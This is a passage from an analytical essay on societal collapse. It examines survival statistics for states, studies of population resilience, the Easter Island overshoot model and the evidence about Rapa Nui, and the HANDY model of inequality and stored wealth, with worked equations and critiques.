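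Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, also argues for constant risk, using 87 civilisations that lasted between 14 and 1,150 years. Harper's curve gives a yearly risk of 0.35 per cent. Harper says half would therefore be gone in about 82 years, but the correct figure is 198. The curve starts at 107 civilisations, 20 more than the sample contains, and takes 58 years to fall to 87. The mismatch could just be a loose fit, but it would also occur if young civilisations ended less often than the constant rate predicts, which would favour Scheffer and colleagues.

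Their larger sample can better detect a change in risk, so I would lean towards rising risk if the list of states were complete, but it is not.

Most of the 324 states come from a list described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024). To qualify, a state needed institutions that could work without a charismatic ruler, and continuous rule over more than one city. These rules are sensible, but they tend to exclude realms that fell apart when their conqueror died. Very short-lived states are also the least likely to leave records. If the list misses many early failures, young states will look safer than they were, so some of the rise in risk with age may come from how the list was compiled.

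The levelling-off has a possible statistical explanation too. Suppose half of all states have a yearly risk of 1 per cent and the other half 0.2 per cent, and these risks never change. The average risk starts at 0.6 per cent. After 200 years most of the higher-risk states have gone, and the average among the survivors is down to 0.33 per cent, although no state has become any safer. The same effect could keep the average flat after the second century even if individual states went on weakening.

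A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as an ending. Kemp includes full collapses, but also Rome's change from republic to empire and Chinese coups that replaced one dynasty with another. When Wang Mang took the throne from the Han, the ruling family lost power but the state kept its territory and people. Many such endings were transitions or smaller changes. Kemp says that separating real collapses from changes of elite would make the list far more useful. Until someone does so, the rising risk applies to political endings in general, and nobody can tell from it whether older states were more likely to collapse.

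Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may weaken because of environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few. These causes are all plausible, but a list of states' start and end dates is not enough to distinguish between them.

The way researchers clean their data can also determine whether decline looks gradual or sudden. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) fits the territory of fourteen empires to a single smooth curve of rise, peak and decline. The researchers first removed several abrupt changes as implausible. They gave two examples of such breaks: the Portuguese Empire lost 90 per cent of its area between 1820 and 1822, and the Mongol Empire shrank from 24 to 11 million square kilometres in a single year. Some sudden drops do reflect how historians record territory, but the Portuguese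 loss coincides with a real event, Brazil's declaration of independence in 1822. Since all fourteen empires declined and the sharpest breaks were removed, the curve's good fit is not evidence that empires usually decline gradually.

### Do frequent setbacks make people more resilient?

A population can recover under a different government or under none, so studying states alone is not enough. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) tracks populations using radiocarbon dates from 16 regions over 30,000 years. More people leave behind more charcoal, bone and other datable remains, so the number of dates from a period is a rough guide to how many people lived then. The paper identifies 154 downturns, periods when the number of dates fell significantly below the expected growth trend.

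They measured recovery by comparing the starting level *b*, the lowest level *x* and the level at the end of the downturn *e*:

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

If activity falls from 100 to 60 and climbs back to 90, the score is 2 × 40 / (40 + 10) − 1, or 0.6. A full recovery scores 1 and no recovery scores 0. The median was 0.64, so most populations regained much of what they had lost.

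The median downturn lasted 98 years, and fewer than a third ended within 50 years. These figures are weaker evidence for gradual decline than they seem, because the team excluded events of ten years or less, which are hard to distinguish from noise. Radiocarbon dating would also have blurred many of the sudden crashes that remained.

Riris and colleagues' main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns both lost less and recovered better. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than several other groups. The team suggests that repeated downturns taught people useful things about their land and strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge. If this is right, a society shielded from every small setback might cope worse with a large one.

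But the way they calculate frequency weakens the case. They divide each downturn's number in the region's sequence by that downturn's length. A region's third downturn gets a rate of 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 300. Short downturns therefore count as frequent partly because they are short. If short downturns also tend to be shallow, some of the link between frequency and resilience results from the calculation itself.

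The sample also has survivorship bias, because a population must survive nine downturns to suffer a tenth. Long sequences therefore come from populations that could recover. The team excluded studies that reported no downturns, so the steadiest populations are missing too.

### Why some well-governed states fell hard

Richard Blanton, Gary Feinman and their colleagues tested whether good government protects a society from collapse by scoring 30 premodern states on such things as fair taxes, impartial courts, limits on rulers and the punishment of corrupt officials. Well-governed states had fewer revolts and higher living standards, according to Blanton's summary in Human Bridges, *Political Collapse* (2024), but their periods of stable policy lasted only 166 years on average, against 152 for the more autocratic states. The difference is small enough to be chance.

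When well-governed states did fail, the consequences tended to be worse than when autocracies failed. Blanton's four main examples are Ming China, Mughal India, Venice and Rome at its height. Their failures brought factional fighting, empty treasuries, food shortages and population loss. Blanton argues that people in these states paid taxes and obeyed the law because they trusted their rulers to keep a bargain. When rulers broke it, cooperation broke down. Subjects of autocrats had never received much from the state, so their villages and neighbourhoods had already organised to look after themselves, and they lost less when the state fell.

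The second half of this argument is more convincing. It fits the city of Rome, which shrank when the state could no longer supply African grain. It also gives a reason why severity might depend on how much people rely on a government, as well as on how quickly it fails.

The explanation of what caused the collapses is weaker. Human Bridges presents the four collapses as sudden results of bad leadership, with no drought or epidemic to blame. But a great epidemic reached the Roman Empire in about 165, fifteen years before the reign of Commodus, the emperor Blanton blames. Drought and disease also struck China in the last years of the Ming. For Venice, Blanton points to the council's failure to remove Doge Giovanni Cornaro, who died in 1629, but the republic lasted until 1797. Blanton may mean that good government ended long before the state did. Even so, the researchers already knew that these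 four states had failed, so the cases cannot show how many other states survived a bad ruler.

### The societies that never reach the sample

Researchers choose which cases belong in each sample. Historians suggested the cases for the Crisis Database, and the team collected about 250. It analysed the 168 with enough information, a requirement that favours literate and recent societies. The results also depend on how historians divide up the past. Seshat treats the Classic Maya collapse as one crisis between 800 and 900, although attackers destroyed Dos Pilas in 761 and Chichén Itzá lasted into the eleventh century. Counting each kingdom separately would add dozens of crises to the sample.

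Peter Turchin, one of the leaders of the Seshat database, argues that states break down when ordinary people grow poorer, too many would-be elites compete for power and the government runs short of money. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field, describes this theory and Seshat as parts of one research programme. This connection might lead researchers to notice crises that fit the theory and overlook those that don't. But a bias towards a theory of recurring cycles would be unlikely to produce the finding that crises have no typical outcome, which makes that finding more credible.

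Even a perfect list of crises could not show how often societies under strain avoid one. Suppose that 1,000 societies face serious shortages. In 800 of them, people adjust their taxes, crops or trade, and nothing happens that a historian would call a crisis. The other 200 have crises, and ten of those end in collapse. In a database of the 200 crises, the rate of collapse would be 5 per cent, but only 1 per cent of all the societies facing shortages collapsed. The Crisis Database includes some near misses, but only those alarming enough for historians to notice. To estimate the lower figure, researchers would have to choose societies by the strain they were under, before finding out what became of them.

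## Overshoot in the simplest model, and the evidence from Easter Island

Mathematical models avoid the problem of choosing cases by their endings, because the modeller states the strain first and then calculates what follows.

Overshoot is growth beyond what an environment can support permanently, made possible by drawing down a stock. The villagers who cut their forest faster than it grows back are in overshoot from the first winter. Everyone stays warm because the remaining trees make up the difference, so nobody sees a reason in their daily lives to stop.

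The best-known simple model of overshoot concerns Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, a Pacific island of 164 square kilometres whose inhabitants carved giant stone statues called moai. When Dutch ships arrived in 1722, the island had perhaps 3,000 people and almost no trees, but old pollen shows that a palm forest once grew there. In *The Simple Economics of Easter Island* (1998), the economists Brander and Taylor tried to explain how the islanders could have grown in number, used up their forest and then declined.

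### Two equations

The model follows a resource S, which stands for the forest and soil together, and a population L:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − abLS

dL/dt = L(n + fabS)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the resource and the population change. Time is measured in decades and the resource in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Easter Island |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | Resource stock | 12,000 at first settlement |
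| L | Population, all of whom work | 40 at first settlement |
| K | Carrying capacity, the largest stock the island can hold | 12,000 |
| r | Growth rate of the resource when it is far below K | 0.04 per decade |
| a | Fraction of the stock one person could harvest in a decade of full-time work | 0.00001 |
| b | Share of working time that people spend harvesting | 0.4 |
| n | Population growth rate with no harvest at all | −0.1 per decade |
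| f | Extra population growth for each unit harvested per person | 4 |

In the first equation, rS(1 − S/K) is natural regrowth. A larger forest drops more seed, but crowding slows its growth, which stops at K. The other term, abLS, is the harvest. Each person takes abS, so the same work brings in less as the stock shrinks.

In the second equation, population growth depends on the harvest per person. With the forest untouched, each settler harvests 0.00001 × 0.4 × 12,000, or 0.048 units a decade. The growth rate is then −0.1 + 4 × 0.048 = 0.092 per decade, a little under 1 per cent a year.

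Brander and Taylor assume open access, meaning anyone may harvest and nobody owns the resource or saves any of it for later. They also keep b fixed, so people spend 60 per cent of their time on statues, tools and houses however hungry they are.

### Where the population settles, and how it gets there

The population stops changing when n + fabS = 0. The resource stock at that point is

S* = −n/(fab) = 0.1/0.000016 = 6,250

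which is a share s = 0.52 of the carrying capacity. For the resource to hold steady too, regrowth must equal the harvest, so r(1 − s) = abL. This gives the steady population:

L* = (r/ab)(1 − s) = 10,000 × 0.48 = about 4,790

The island could hardly support more than this. The stock regrows fastest when it is at half of K, adding rK/4 = 120 units a decade. Each person needs 0.025 units a decade for births to balance deaths, so the island can permanently feed at most 4,800 people.

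The growth rate r does not appear in the formula for S*, so a faster-growing forest eventually supports more people with the same amount of food each. Extra food leads to extra births until food per person falls back to 0.025 units, a mechanism Thomas Malthus described in 1798.

To see whether the population approaches its steady level smoothly, suppose that the stock is slightly above S*, by an amount x, and the population slightly above L*, by an amount y. Multiplying out the two equations and dropping the tiny terms that contain x² or xy leaves

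dx/dt = −rs·x − abS*·y

dy/dt = fabL*·x

This step is called linearising. Differentiating the first line and substituting the second gives a single equation for x. Since fabS* equals the size of n, written |n|, and abL* equals r(1 − s), it comes to

d²x/dt² + rs·dx/dt + |n|r(1 − s)·x = 0

The same equation describes a weight on a spring, with rs as the friction and |n|r(1 − s) as the stiffness. The weight creeps back to its resting place if there is enough friction, but otherwise it swings past and returns several times.

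A trial solution in which x changes as e^(zt) turns this into z² + rs·z + |n|r(1 − s) = 0. The solutions involve the square root of r²s² − 4|n|r(1 − s). If that quantity is negative, the stock and population swing above and below their steady levels. Dividing by r gives the condition for a smooth approach:

rs² ≥ 4|n|(1 − s)

For Easter Island, the left side is 0.04 × 0.52² = 0.011 and the right side is 4 × 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.19. The resource regrows about eighteen times too slowly for a smooth approach, which would need an r of at least 0.71 per decade.

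The negative feedback between food and population eventually damps the swings. But it acts late, because the population responds to the food people can gather now from forest that accumulated over centuries, while the permanent limit on population depends on how fast the forest grows back.

### A slow palm and a fast one

Brander and Taylor start their simulation with 40 settlers in AD 400. For three centuries the settlers hardly affect the forest. After about 900 years the population is about 10,000, more than twice the number the island can permanently feed.

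When the population peaks at ten thousand, births equal deaths and the resource stock has fallen to 6,250. The stock keeps shrinking because people harvest 4 per cent of it each decade and it grows back by only 1.9 per cent. The harvest per person therefore keeps falling, and deaths overtake births. The stock reaches its lowest point about 250 years after the population peak. By 1722 the simulated population has fallen to about 3,800.

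Brander and Taylor use the type of tree to explain why the same thing did not happen on other Polynesian islands, where settlers also cleared forests. They identify Easter Island's palm with the Chilean wine palm, which takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, compared with seven to ten for the coconut and Fiji fan palms common elsewhere. To model these faster trees, they raise r to 0.35 and change nothing else.

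| | Slow palm | Fast palm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth rate r, per decade | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Steady resource stock | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| Steady population | 4,792 | 41,927 |
| Highest population | About 10,000 | 42,245 |
| Peak above the steady level | About 110% | 0.8% |
| Size of each swing compared with the one before | About 21% | About 0.2% |

The fast palm still falls short of 0.71, so the human population overshoots, but only by a few hundred people in 42,000, too few for an archaeologist to detect. A fast-growing crop would have the same effect if people lived mainly on it. Brander and Taylor admit that the conversion from years-to-fruit into r is a guess, but the contrast is so large that a moderate error would not remove it.

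They also use the model to explain twelve "mystery islands", which Polynesians settled but which were empty when Europeans found them. If K is smaller than S*, even an untouched forest feeds people too poorly for births to match deaths, and the settlers die out. All but one of the twelve had a relatively small carrying capacity. This argument is weaker than the one about palms, because it assumes that a person's harvest depends on the total size of the forest. Someone gathering food in a forest half the size, with the trees just as close together, would presumably gather it just as fast.

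The decline in the slow-palm run is also very slow. The population falls from 10,000 to 3,800 over some four centuries, a loss of about 0.23 per cent a year, and the steepest annual loss is only about 0.26 per cent. Brander and Taylor call this overshooting and collapse, but by Tainter's criterion, which limits a collapse to a few decades, it is a long decline.

No choice of starting point would make the decline much faster. Since n is −0.1 per decade, the population cannot shrink by more than about 1 per cent a year, or 26 per cent in thirty years, even with no harvest. Real people without food die within weeks. The equations can show that a population will exceed its limit, but they are a poor guide to how suddenly it would fall.

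Such a slow change would also be hard for the people living through it to notice. Brander and Taylor estimate that the forest never shrank by more than 5 per cent in a typical lifetime of about 30 years. Anyone who planted a palm would probably have died before it matured.

### Hunger, and a tax that could prevent the crash

People probably wouldn't keep carving statues for most of the day while their children starved. In *Some Further Economics of Easter Island*, Pezzey and Anderies (2000) therefore gave each person a subsistence need, a minimum harvest that comes before anything else. They set it at 0.015 units a decade, below the 0.025 at which the population holds steady.

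People now shift their time towards food as the resource shrinks. The share of time they spend harvesting is b + (1 − b)m/(aS), where m is the minimum need. This share is 47.5 per cent with the full forest, 70 per cent when a quarter of the stock is left, and 100 per cent at an eighth, when all carving and building stops.

This sensible response makes the crash worse. Working harder keeps people fed for longer, so the population goes on growing and draws the stock down further. The population peaks at about 16,000 instead of 10,000 and then falls much further. All work other than harvesting stops from about 1150 to 1650. If the need exceeds 0.0177, booms and busts repeat for ever.

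Pezzey and Anderies then added a tax on the harvest, with the proceeds shared equally. The island had no treasury, so the tax represents a taboo or social pressure against taking too much. It makes food more expensive relative to other goods, so people spend less time harvesting. The tax rate rises with the population and reaches half its maximum at 4,000 people.

Without a subsistence need, a maximum tax rate of 100 per cent removes almost all of the overshoot. With a need of 0.015, the maximum has to be about 300 per cent, and with 0.02, about 600 per cent. The tax also has to take effect early, because once people need every hour to find food, they cannot respond to it by doing something else.

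Pezzey and Anderies found a suitable tax by trial and error, and could see the whole simulated future while doing so. They showed that a rule could have prevented the crash in the model. This is not evidence that islanders who had never seen such a crash would have agreed on the rule in time, a question they leave open.

### Did the islanders crash?

Jared Diamond made the island famous as a warning. Big Think quotes him calling it the "clearest example of a society that destroyed itself by overexploiting its own resources". In the usual version, about 15,000 people cut down the trees and killed off much of the wildlife. Famine, war and cannibalism followed in the 1600s, and only 10 to 20 per cent of the population survived.

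The collapse Diamond described would have been much faster than the one in Brander and Taylor's model. A fall in population from 15,000 to 3,000 over the whole seventeenth century is a loss of 1.6 per cent a year, while the model's population never falls by more than about 1 per cent a year. So the model does not explain that collapse, even if Diamond was right about it.

Later research also puts settlement about eight centuries after the date used in the simulation. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most recent estimates fall between 1150 and 1280. The difference matters because overshoot takes time to build up.

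If the 40 settlers arrive in 1250 and every other value stays the same, the equations give about 2,600 people in 1722. If they arrive in 1200, the figure is about 3,700. Both are near the Dutch-era estimate of 3,000, and in both cases the population is still growing. With the date corrected, Brander and Taylor's model therefore gives roughly the right population without a crash. But it also leaves about nine-tenths of the resource intact, when the palms had largely gone.

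#### Radiocarbon dates

Researchers disagree about whether radiocarbon dates show a fall in population before 1722. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, used 244 dates from 95 sites to track the island's population. They found a decline between about 1450 and 1550, and linked it to a drier climate and the loss of palms. In their account, drought lowers the limit on population by reducing how much food the land can produce, so the population could fall even if it had never exceeded the original limit.

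The climate part of their case is weak. They infer past rainfall from an index of Pacific air pressure, but in modern records the correlation between that index and the island's yearly rainfall is only −0.34, so the index accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation.

DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, argue that the decline may come from a bend in the radiocarbon calibration curve, which is steep between about 1375 and 1500 and then flattens. A common method of summing dates produces a false peak followed by a false drop where the curve bends like this.

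Researchers simulated many possible population histories for Easter Island, calculated the radiocarbon dates each would have left behind, and kept the 1,000 histories that best matched 201 actual dates. They did this for four versions of a model in which the population grows towards a limit. The limit was fixed in one version and affected by palm cover, climate or both in the others. In every version, the population grew until Europeans arrived.

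This is good evidence that the dates can be explained without a crash, but weaker evidence that none happened. All four versions assumed growth towards a limit, so none of them tested for a sudden crash from some other cause, such as war. DiNapoli and colleagues also had too few dates to distinguish between the four.

#### Ancient genomes

DNA provides an independent test of the supposed crash. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders from remains that collectors had taken to Paris in the 1870s and 1930s. Most of these islanders had probably lived between the supposed crash and the disasters of the 1860s. A population that has recently shrunk to a few survivors has a distinctive pattern in its DNA, in which certain variants occur together more often than they would by chance.

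The team simulated population histories with and without a crash and compared the resulting DNA with the real genomes. Histories in which only 10 to 50 per cent of the population survived did not fit, and the best match had no crash. This rules out Diamond's version fairly firmly, though a loss of a fifth or a third could have gone undetected.

The genomes also suggest that the population grew by less than 0.3 per cent a year, a third of the initial rate in Brander and Taylor's model. At 0.3 per cent, a population quadruples between 1250 and 1722, so the island would have needed more than 700 founders to reach 3,000 people, rather than the 40 in the model. This comparison is loose because geneticists estimate the effective population, roughly the number of people who contribute to later generations, rather than the total. Even so, slower growth would make overshoot less likely.

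#### Farmland

The survey of farmland got more press coverage, but its findings are less certain. Islanders improved their poor soil by covering it with broken rock, which kept in moisture and released minerals. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, trained a computer program to recognise these rock gardens in infrared satellite images. They found 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, whereas an earlier survey had estimated between 4.9 and 21.1.

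They calculated from this area that sweet potatoes from the gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people, and about 2,000 when averaged across their assumptions. Adding 50% to the average for fish and other crops gave 3,000, which matches the population early European visitors reported.

The match depends on an arithmetic error. The table behind these figures treats 0.76 square kilometres as 760 hectares, but it is 76 hectares. Columbia Magazine's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* gives the area as about 188 acres, which is also 76 hectares. With the correct area, the gardens could have fed no more than 390 people, and the estimate for the whole island drops to about 300.

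The island certainly had more than 300 people, so either the survey missed most of the gardens or most of the food came from elsewhere. Critics cited in Archaeology magazine's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* suspect both. They say the survey missed known gardens on the slopes of a large volcano and ignored other kinds of farming. Modern building and ploughing have also destroyed some gardens. The survey may well be right that earlier researchers mistook roads and lava flows for gardens, but it does not show how many people the island could feed.

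#### Statues, trees and the disaster of the 1860s

Brander and Taylor believed that carving had stopped by 1500, and Pezzey and Anderies adjusted their version to match. A 2025 study of the main quarry, *Megalithic statue (moai) production on Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)*, dates the carving and raising of statues to the thirteenth through seventeenth centuries. DiNapoli and colleagues cite evidence that people continued to build monuments after Europeans arrived.

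The loss of the forest is undisputed. Settlers burned and cleared it, and the rats they brought probably contributed by eating the seeds. But DiNapoli and colleagues report no evidence that palms were an important food, and argue that clearing them made room for gardens. If so, the harvest could have risen as the forest disappeared, contrary to the assumption in the equations.

The genomes are the best evidence against a crash, partly because they come from a separate team. DiNapoli, Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo worked on both the radiocarbon and the farmland studies, so those two are not fully independent of each other. It now seems very unlikely that the island lost more than half its people before 1722, though a smaller or briefer decline remains possible.

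The island did suffer a sudden population collapse later, but it was unrelated to the islanders' use of their forest. About 3,000 people lived there in 1862, when slave raiders from Peru began carrying off about a third of them. A few captives returned and brought smallpox. By 1877 the population was 111, a fall of 96 per cent in fifteen years, or about 20 per cent a year.

### What the model still teaches

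The mathematics is correct whatever happened on Easter Island. A population can far exceed its permanent limit without drought, invasion or unusual greed if it depends on one slowly renewing resource, anyone may harvest that resource, and the population grows with the harvest. To apply the condition rs² ≥ 4|n|(1 − s), a researcher needs to measure how fast the resource recovers compared with how fast the population responds.

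Modellers still build on these equations. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) presents them as a very simple forerunner of models that divide society into elites and commoners.

The episode also shows the risk of judging a model by how well it fits. Brander and Taylor chose seven numbers for their model, including the 40 founders, and had only a handful of rough dates and population estimates to match. The model matched them quite well, which Brander and Taylor called tentative support for their explanation. Several of those dates and estimates have since turned out to be wrong or doubtful. The model was flexible enough to reproduce a crash that probably never happened, so it could reproduce many other histories too.

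Real societies can often avoid the conditions the model assumes. Newfoundland's cod stocks had fallen below 5 per cent of their 1960 level by 1992, when the fishery closed. Overfishing depleted the cod much as the model would suggest, but Newfoundlanders could buy food from elsewhere, so their population did not have to fall too. Brander and Taylor also note that families in modern rich countries tend to have fewer children as incomes rise, which weakens the link between harvest and births that drives the overshoot.

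Overshoot may do more harm when combined with a shock such as drought. In Chaco Canyon, in what is now New Mexico, people built "great houses" of up to 700 rooms from about AD 1000. After a drought began in 1134, they stopped building and abandoned much of the land. Yet the drought was no worse than others they had survived in the previous century. Tainter suggests that a growing population had already stretched the economy past its limits. If he is right, overshoot contributed to Chaco's collapse by using up the reserves that had carried people through earlier dry years. Brander and Taylor leave weather out of their equations and assume that a depleted resource always begins to recover when people take less. A sudden break requires either a shock like the one at Chaco or a resource that can tip into a second stable state and stay there.

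## Inequality and stored wealth: the HANDY model

Savings can also make an overshoot end abruptly, because people with full granaries do not feel a shortage when it begins. In Brander and Taylor's model, the islanders store nothing and all consume equal amounts. *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) added a store of wealth and a class of people who consume more than the rest.

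### Four equations

The model follows the number of commoners C, the number of elites E, nature N and stored wealth W:

dC/dt = (β − α_C)C

dE/dt = (β − α_E)E

dN/dt = γN(λ − N) − δCN

dW/dt = δCN − F(sC + κsE)

Time is in years, and nature and wealth share an invented unit, the eco-dollar.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β | Birth rate | 0.03 |
| α_C, α_E | Death rates of commoners and elites | 0.01 when well fed, up to 0.07 in famine |
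| γ | Regrowth rate of nature | 0.01 |
| λ | Size of nature when nobody harvests it | 100 |
| δ | Depletion rate, the share of nature that one worker harvests in a year | Varies |
| s | A commoner's full pay for a year | 0.0005 |
| κ | Elite pay as a multiple of commoner pay | 1, 10 or 100 |
| F | Share of full pay that people actually receive | Between 0 and 1 |

Nature regrows the way Brander and Taylor's forest does. Only commoners work, and their harvest, δCN, goes into the store, from which everyone draws pay. F stays at 1 until the store falls below ten years' full pay for the whole population. Below that level, F falls in proportion to the store.

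A commoner's death rate is 0.01 + 0.06(1 − F). For elites, κF replaces F, and their death rate stays at 0.01 as long as κF is at least 1. Well-fed people therefore increase by 2 per cent a year, and people with nothing decrease by 4 per cent a year, which would reduce their number by about 70 per cent in thirty years. That annual rate of decline is four times the fastest possible in Brander and Taylor's model.

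Commoners' births and deaths balance when F, the fraction of full pay that people receive, is 2/3. Elites are paid κ times as much as commoners, so their births and deaths balance when F is 2/(3κ). If κ is 100, the elite population keeps growing until pay has fallen below 1 per cent of the full rate, by which time the commoners are starving.

### How a store delays famine

In a society without elites, the number of people who can live there permanently is

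C* = (γ/δ)(λ − 2s/(3δ))

This is largest when δ is 6.67 × 10⁻⁶, which keeps nature at half its full size, where it regrows fastest. Motesharrei and colleagues started each run with 100 commoners, untouched nature and no stored wealth, and raised the depletion rate from run to run. The outcomes below come from their runs, and the other figures are calculated from their equations.

| Depletion rate δ | Multiple of the best rate | Steady population | Largest store per person, in years of full pay | Outcome |
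| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.67 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 75,000 | About 16 | Smooth approach to the steady level |
| 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 | 48,000 | About 110 | Overshoot, then shrinking swings |
| 2.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 32,800 | About 200 | Booms and crashes that repeat for ever |
| 3.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 | 24,800 | About 290 | Everyone dies and nature does not recover |

In the last run, the harvest first falls short of consumption around year 280, when the population is about 26,000. Nobody goes hungry, because the store still holds about 150 years of consumption per person. The population keeps growing by 2 per cent a year, and rationing starts only about 63 years later. By then there are roughly 90,000 people, more than three times the number the land could have fed permanently, and almost nothing is left to harvest.

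Stored wealth causes nearly all of this overshoot. Without it, people in the same run would eat only what they harvested each year, and the population would rise about 10 per cent above its steady level and then settle. Slow regrowth cannot explain the crash, because depleted nature in HANDY regrows 250 times faster than the slow-growing palm in Brander and Taylor's model.

Motesharrei and colleagues suggest watching total wealth for a warning, because it starts to fall at about the time the population passes its permanent limit. In the last run, that would give people about sixty years' notice, but they would have to believe the figures while they still had plenty to eat.

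The delay is real, but HANDY exaggerates it. No farming society has kept 290 years of food for each person. Stored grain rots, and if a tenth of the store spoiled each year, it would never hold more than about 50 years of food per person. The workers in this run also start out harvesting more than seven times what they consume. Real people who could do that would probably eat better or work less.

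The last run, which Motesharrei and colleagues call "irreversible", is irreversible only because their simulation moves forward a year at a time. Regrowth and harvest are both proportional to N, so in the exact equations nature can shrink to a minute remnant but never to zero. In the simulation, once there are more than about 54,500 people, the harvest calculated for one year exceeds what remains of a depleted stock plus its regrowth, and the stock is gone for good. Real species do die out when very few are left, so a permanent loss is believable, but the point at which it happens here depends on the length of the time step and has no basis in ecology.

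### How inequality alone can cause a collapse

For their best-known run, Motesharrei and colleagues took the smooth case from the top of the table and added a tiny elite that consumes 100 times as much per head as commoners. For about 500 years the two runs look much the same. Then the elites' consumption uses up the stored wealth, commoners starve, and the harvest fails for lack of workers. The elites die last, and nature recovers fully.

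The elite population in this run starts at 0.001 people and grows by 2 per cent a year. After 500 years it numbers about 20 people, who together consume as much as 2,000 commoners. After another 200 years it would number about 1,000 and consume as much as 100,000 commoners. If the elite started with one person, it would reach any given size about 350 years sooner, so the long period of apparent stability comes largely from the choice of starting number.

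Slow divergence of this kind also occurs outside HANDY. *Sustainability, collapse and oscillations in a simple World-Earth model* (2017) describes a separate model, with fossil fuels and accumulated capital, in which paths to quite different outcomes can remain almost indistinguishable for centuries.

Motesharrei and colleagues argue that wealth also shields the people who could change course. Elites do not go hungry until long after commoners do, and they can point to centuries without disaster as a reason to do nothing. They suggest that this helps explain why Roman and Maya elites seemed oblivious to the approaching collapse. This is psychologically plausible, but the Maya case fits poorly because the courts of Dos Pilas and Cancuén were early victims. In HANDY, commoners suffer first, which is nearly the opposite of the pattern Middleton reports, in which elites often suffered most.

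In the HANDY model, high inequality combined with a depletion rate fifteen times the optimal rate destroys both nature and the human population. The final collapse takes about 250 years from the peak of wealth, compared with more than 400 years at the optimal rate.

An unequal society can also reach a steady state in HANDY, but only if both classes stop growing at the same level of pay. Motesharrei and colleagues achieved this by cutting the inequality factor κ to 10, lowering the elites' birth rate to 0.02 and raising the commoners' to 0.065. With a depletion rate of 6.35 × 10⁻⁶, the population approaches the steady state smoothly. At about twice that rate, it oscillates before settling. They use these runs to suggest that reducing inequality and controlling population growth could prevent collapse.

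For births and deaths to balance in this sustainable society, commoners must live on a twelfth of what the paper calls a subsistence salary. Each year 6.5 per cent of them die, which in a steady population means an average life of about 15 years, compared with 50 for the elites. The commoners' birth rate is more than double the usual value. The society is sustainable because commoners are born as fast as they starve, so a lasting steady state can be harsher for most people than some collapses.

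### Later mathematics

Motesharrei and colleagues ran simulations, so other parameter values might give a different result. Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, proved that a whole class of such models must end in collapse. They define collapse as the extinction of both elites and commoners, however long it takes, which is far more extreme than Tainter's meaning.

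The proof assumes some smoothness, that the elites' growth rate is never lower than the commoners', and that elites are still increasing when the number of commoners holds steady. It also assumes that neither population can grow without limit and that elites cannot survive without commoners to feed them.

Under these conditions the ratio of commoners to elites can never rise. Whenever the number of commoners levels off, the number of elites is still growing, so the ratio drops by at least a fixed fraction. If this keeps happening, the ratio approaches zero. Since the number of elites is limited, the number of commoners must also approach zero, and then the elites starve. The only other possibility is that the number of commoners falls steadily, which ends the same way. The argument holds even if the weather, the harvest or the degree of inequality varies over time.

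The theorem applies to any κ above 1 when both classes have the same birth and death rates. Even an elite that consumed only 1 per cent more than everyone else would eventually destroy its society. While the number of commoners was steady, such an elite would grow by 0.04 per cent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Since societies with far greater inequality have lasted for centuries, something in real life must limit the size of elites.

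Akhavan and Yorke added a term for downward mobility, which turns some elites into commoners each year, at a rate that rises as the elite grows. They found that the society can then sometimes reach a steady state. Their historical example is primogeniture, in which the eldest son alone inherits the family's wealth. Downward mobility seems to explain how unequal societies last better than a commoner birth rate of 65 per thousand does.

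Tonnelier (2023), in *Sustainability or societal collapse*, examined how the outcome changes with the depletion rate and the inequality factor. For some values, a sustainable steady state and cycles of prosperity and collapse are both possible. Two societies with the same rules and resources could therefore have different futures because they started with different populations or stores, so the settings in the table do not always determine the outcome on their own.

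In *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024), Patry, Morel and colleagues added random shocks to HANDY's model of a society without elites. They added or removed a random share of the population each year and ran each case 1,000 times. With shocks that typically changed the population by 3 per cent, no society collapsed at the best depletion rate or at 2.5 times that rate, and fewer than 1 per cent did at four times that rate. At 5.5 times the best rate, every society dies if there are no shocks, but with shocks about a tenth were still alive after 1,000 years.

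With larger shocks, typically of 10 per cent, over 40 per cent of the societies at four times the best rate had collapsed after 1,000 years. Even at the best rate, half collapsed once typical shocks reached about 25 per cent. Patry and colleagues conclude that the interaction between people and nature decides the outcome as long as shocks are small. They put the limit at about 10 per cent in their abstract and about 3 per cent in their conclusion, and the lower figure fits their results better. They drew the shocks from a bell curve, which makes extreme years very rare. With typical shocks of 3 per cent, a loss like the Black Death's would practically never occur, so the runs are weak evidence about rare, huge disasters.

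In *Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model*, Grammaticos, Willox and Satsuma (2019) present a simpler version without classes, which can also reach a steady state, cycle for ever or collapse. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* extends it with a resource that never grows back, such as a mineral. A large stock of this resource can sustain the population for so long that the society appears to have reached a steady state, although it will still collapse.

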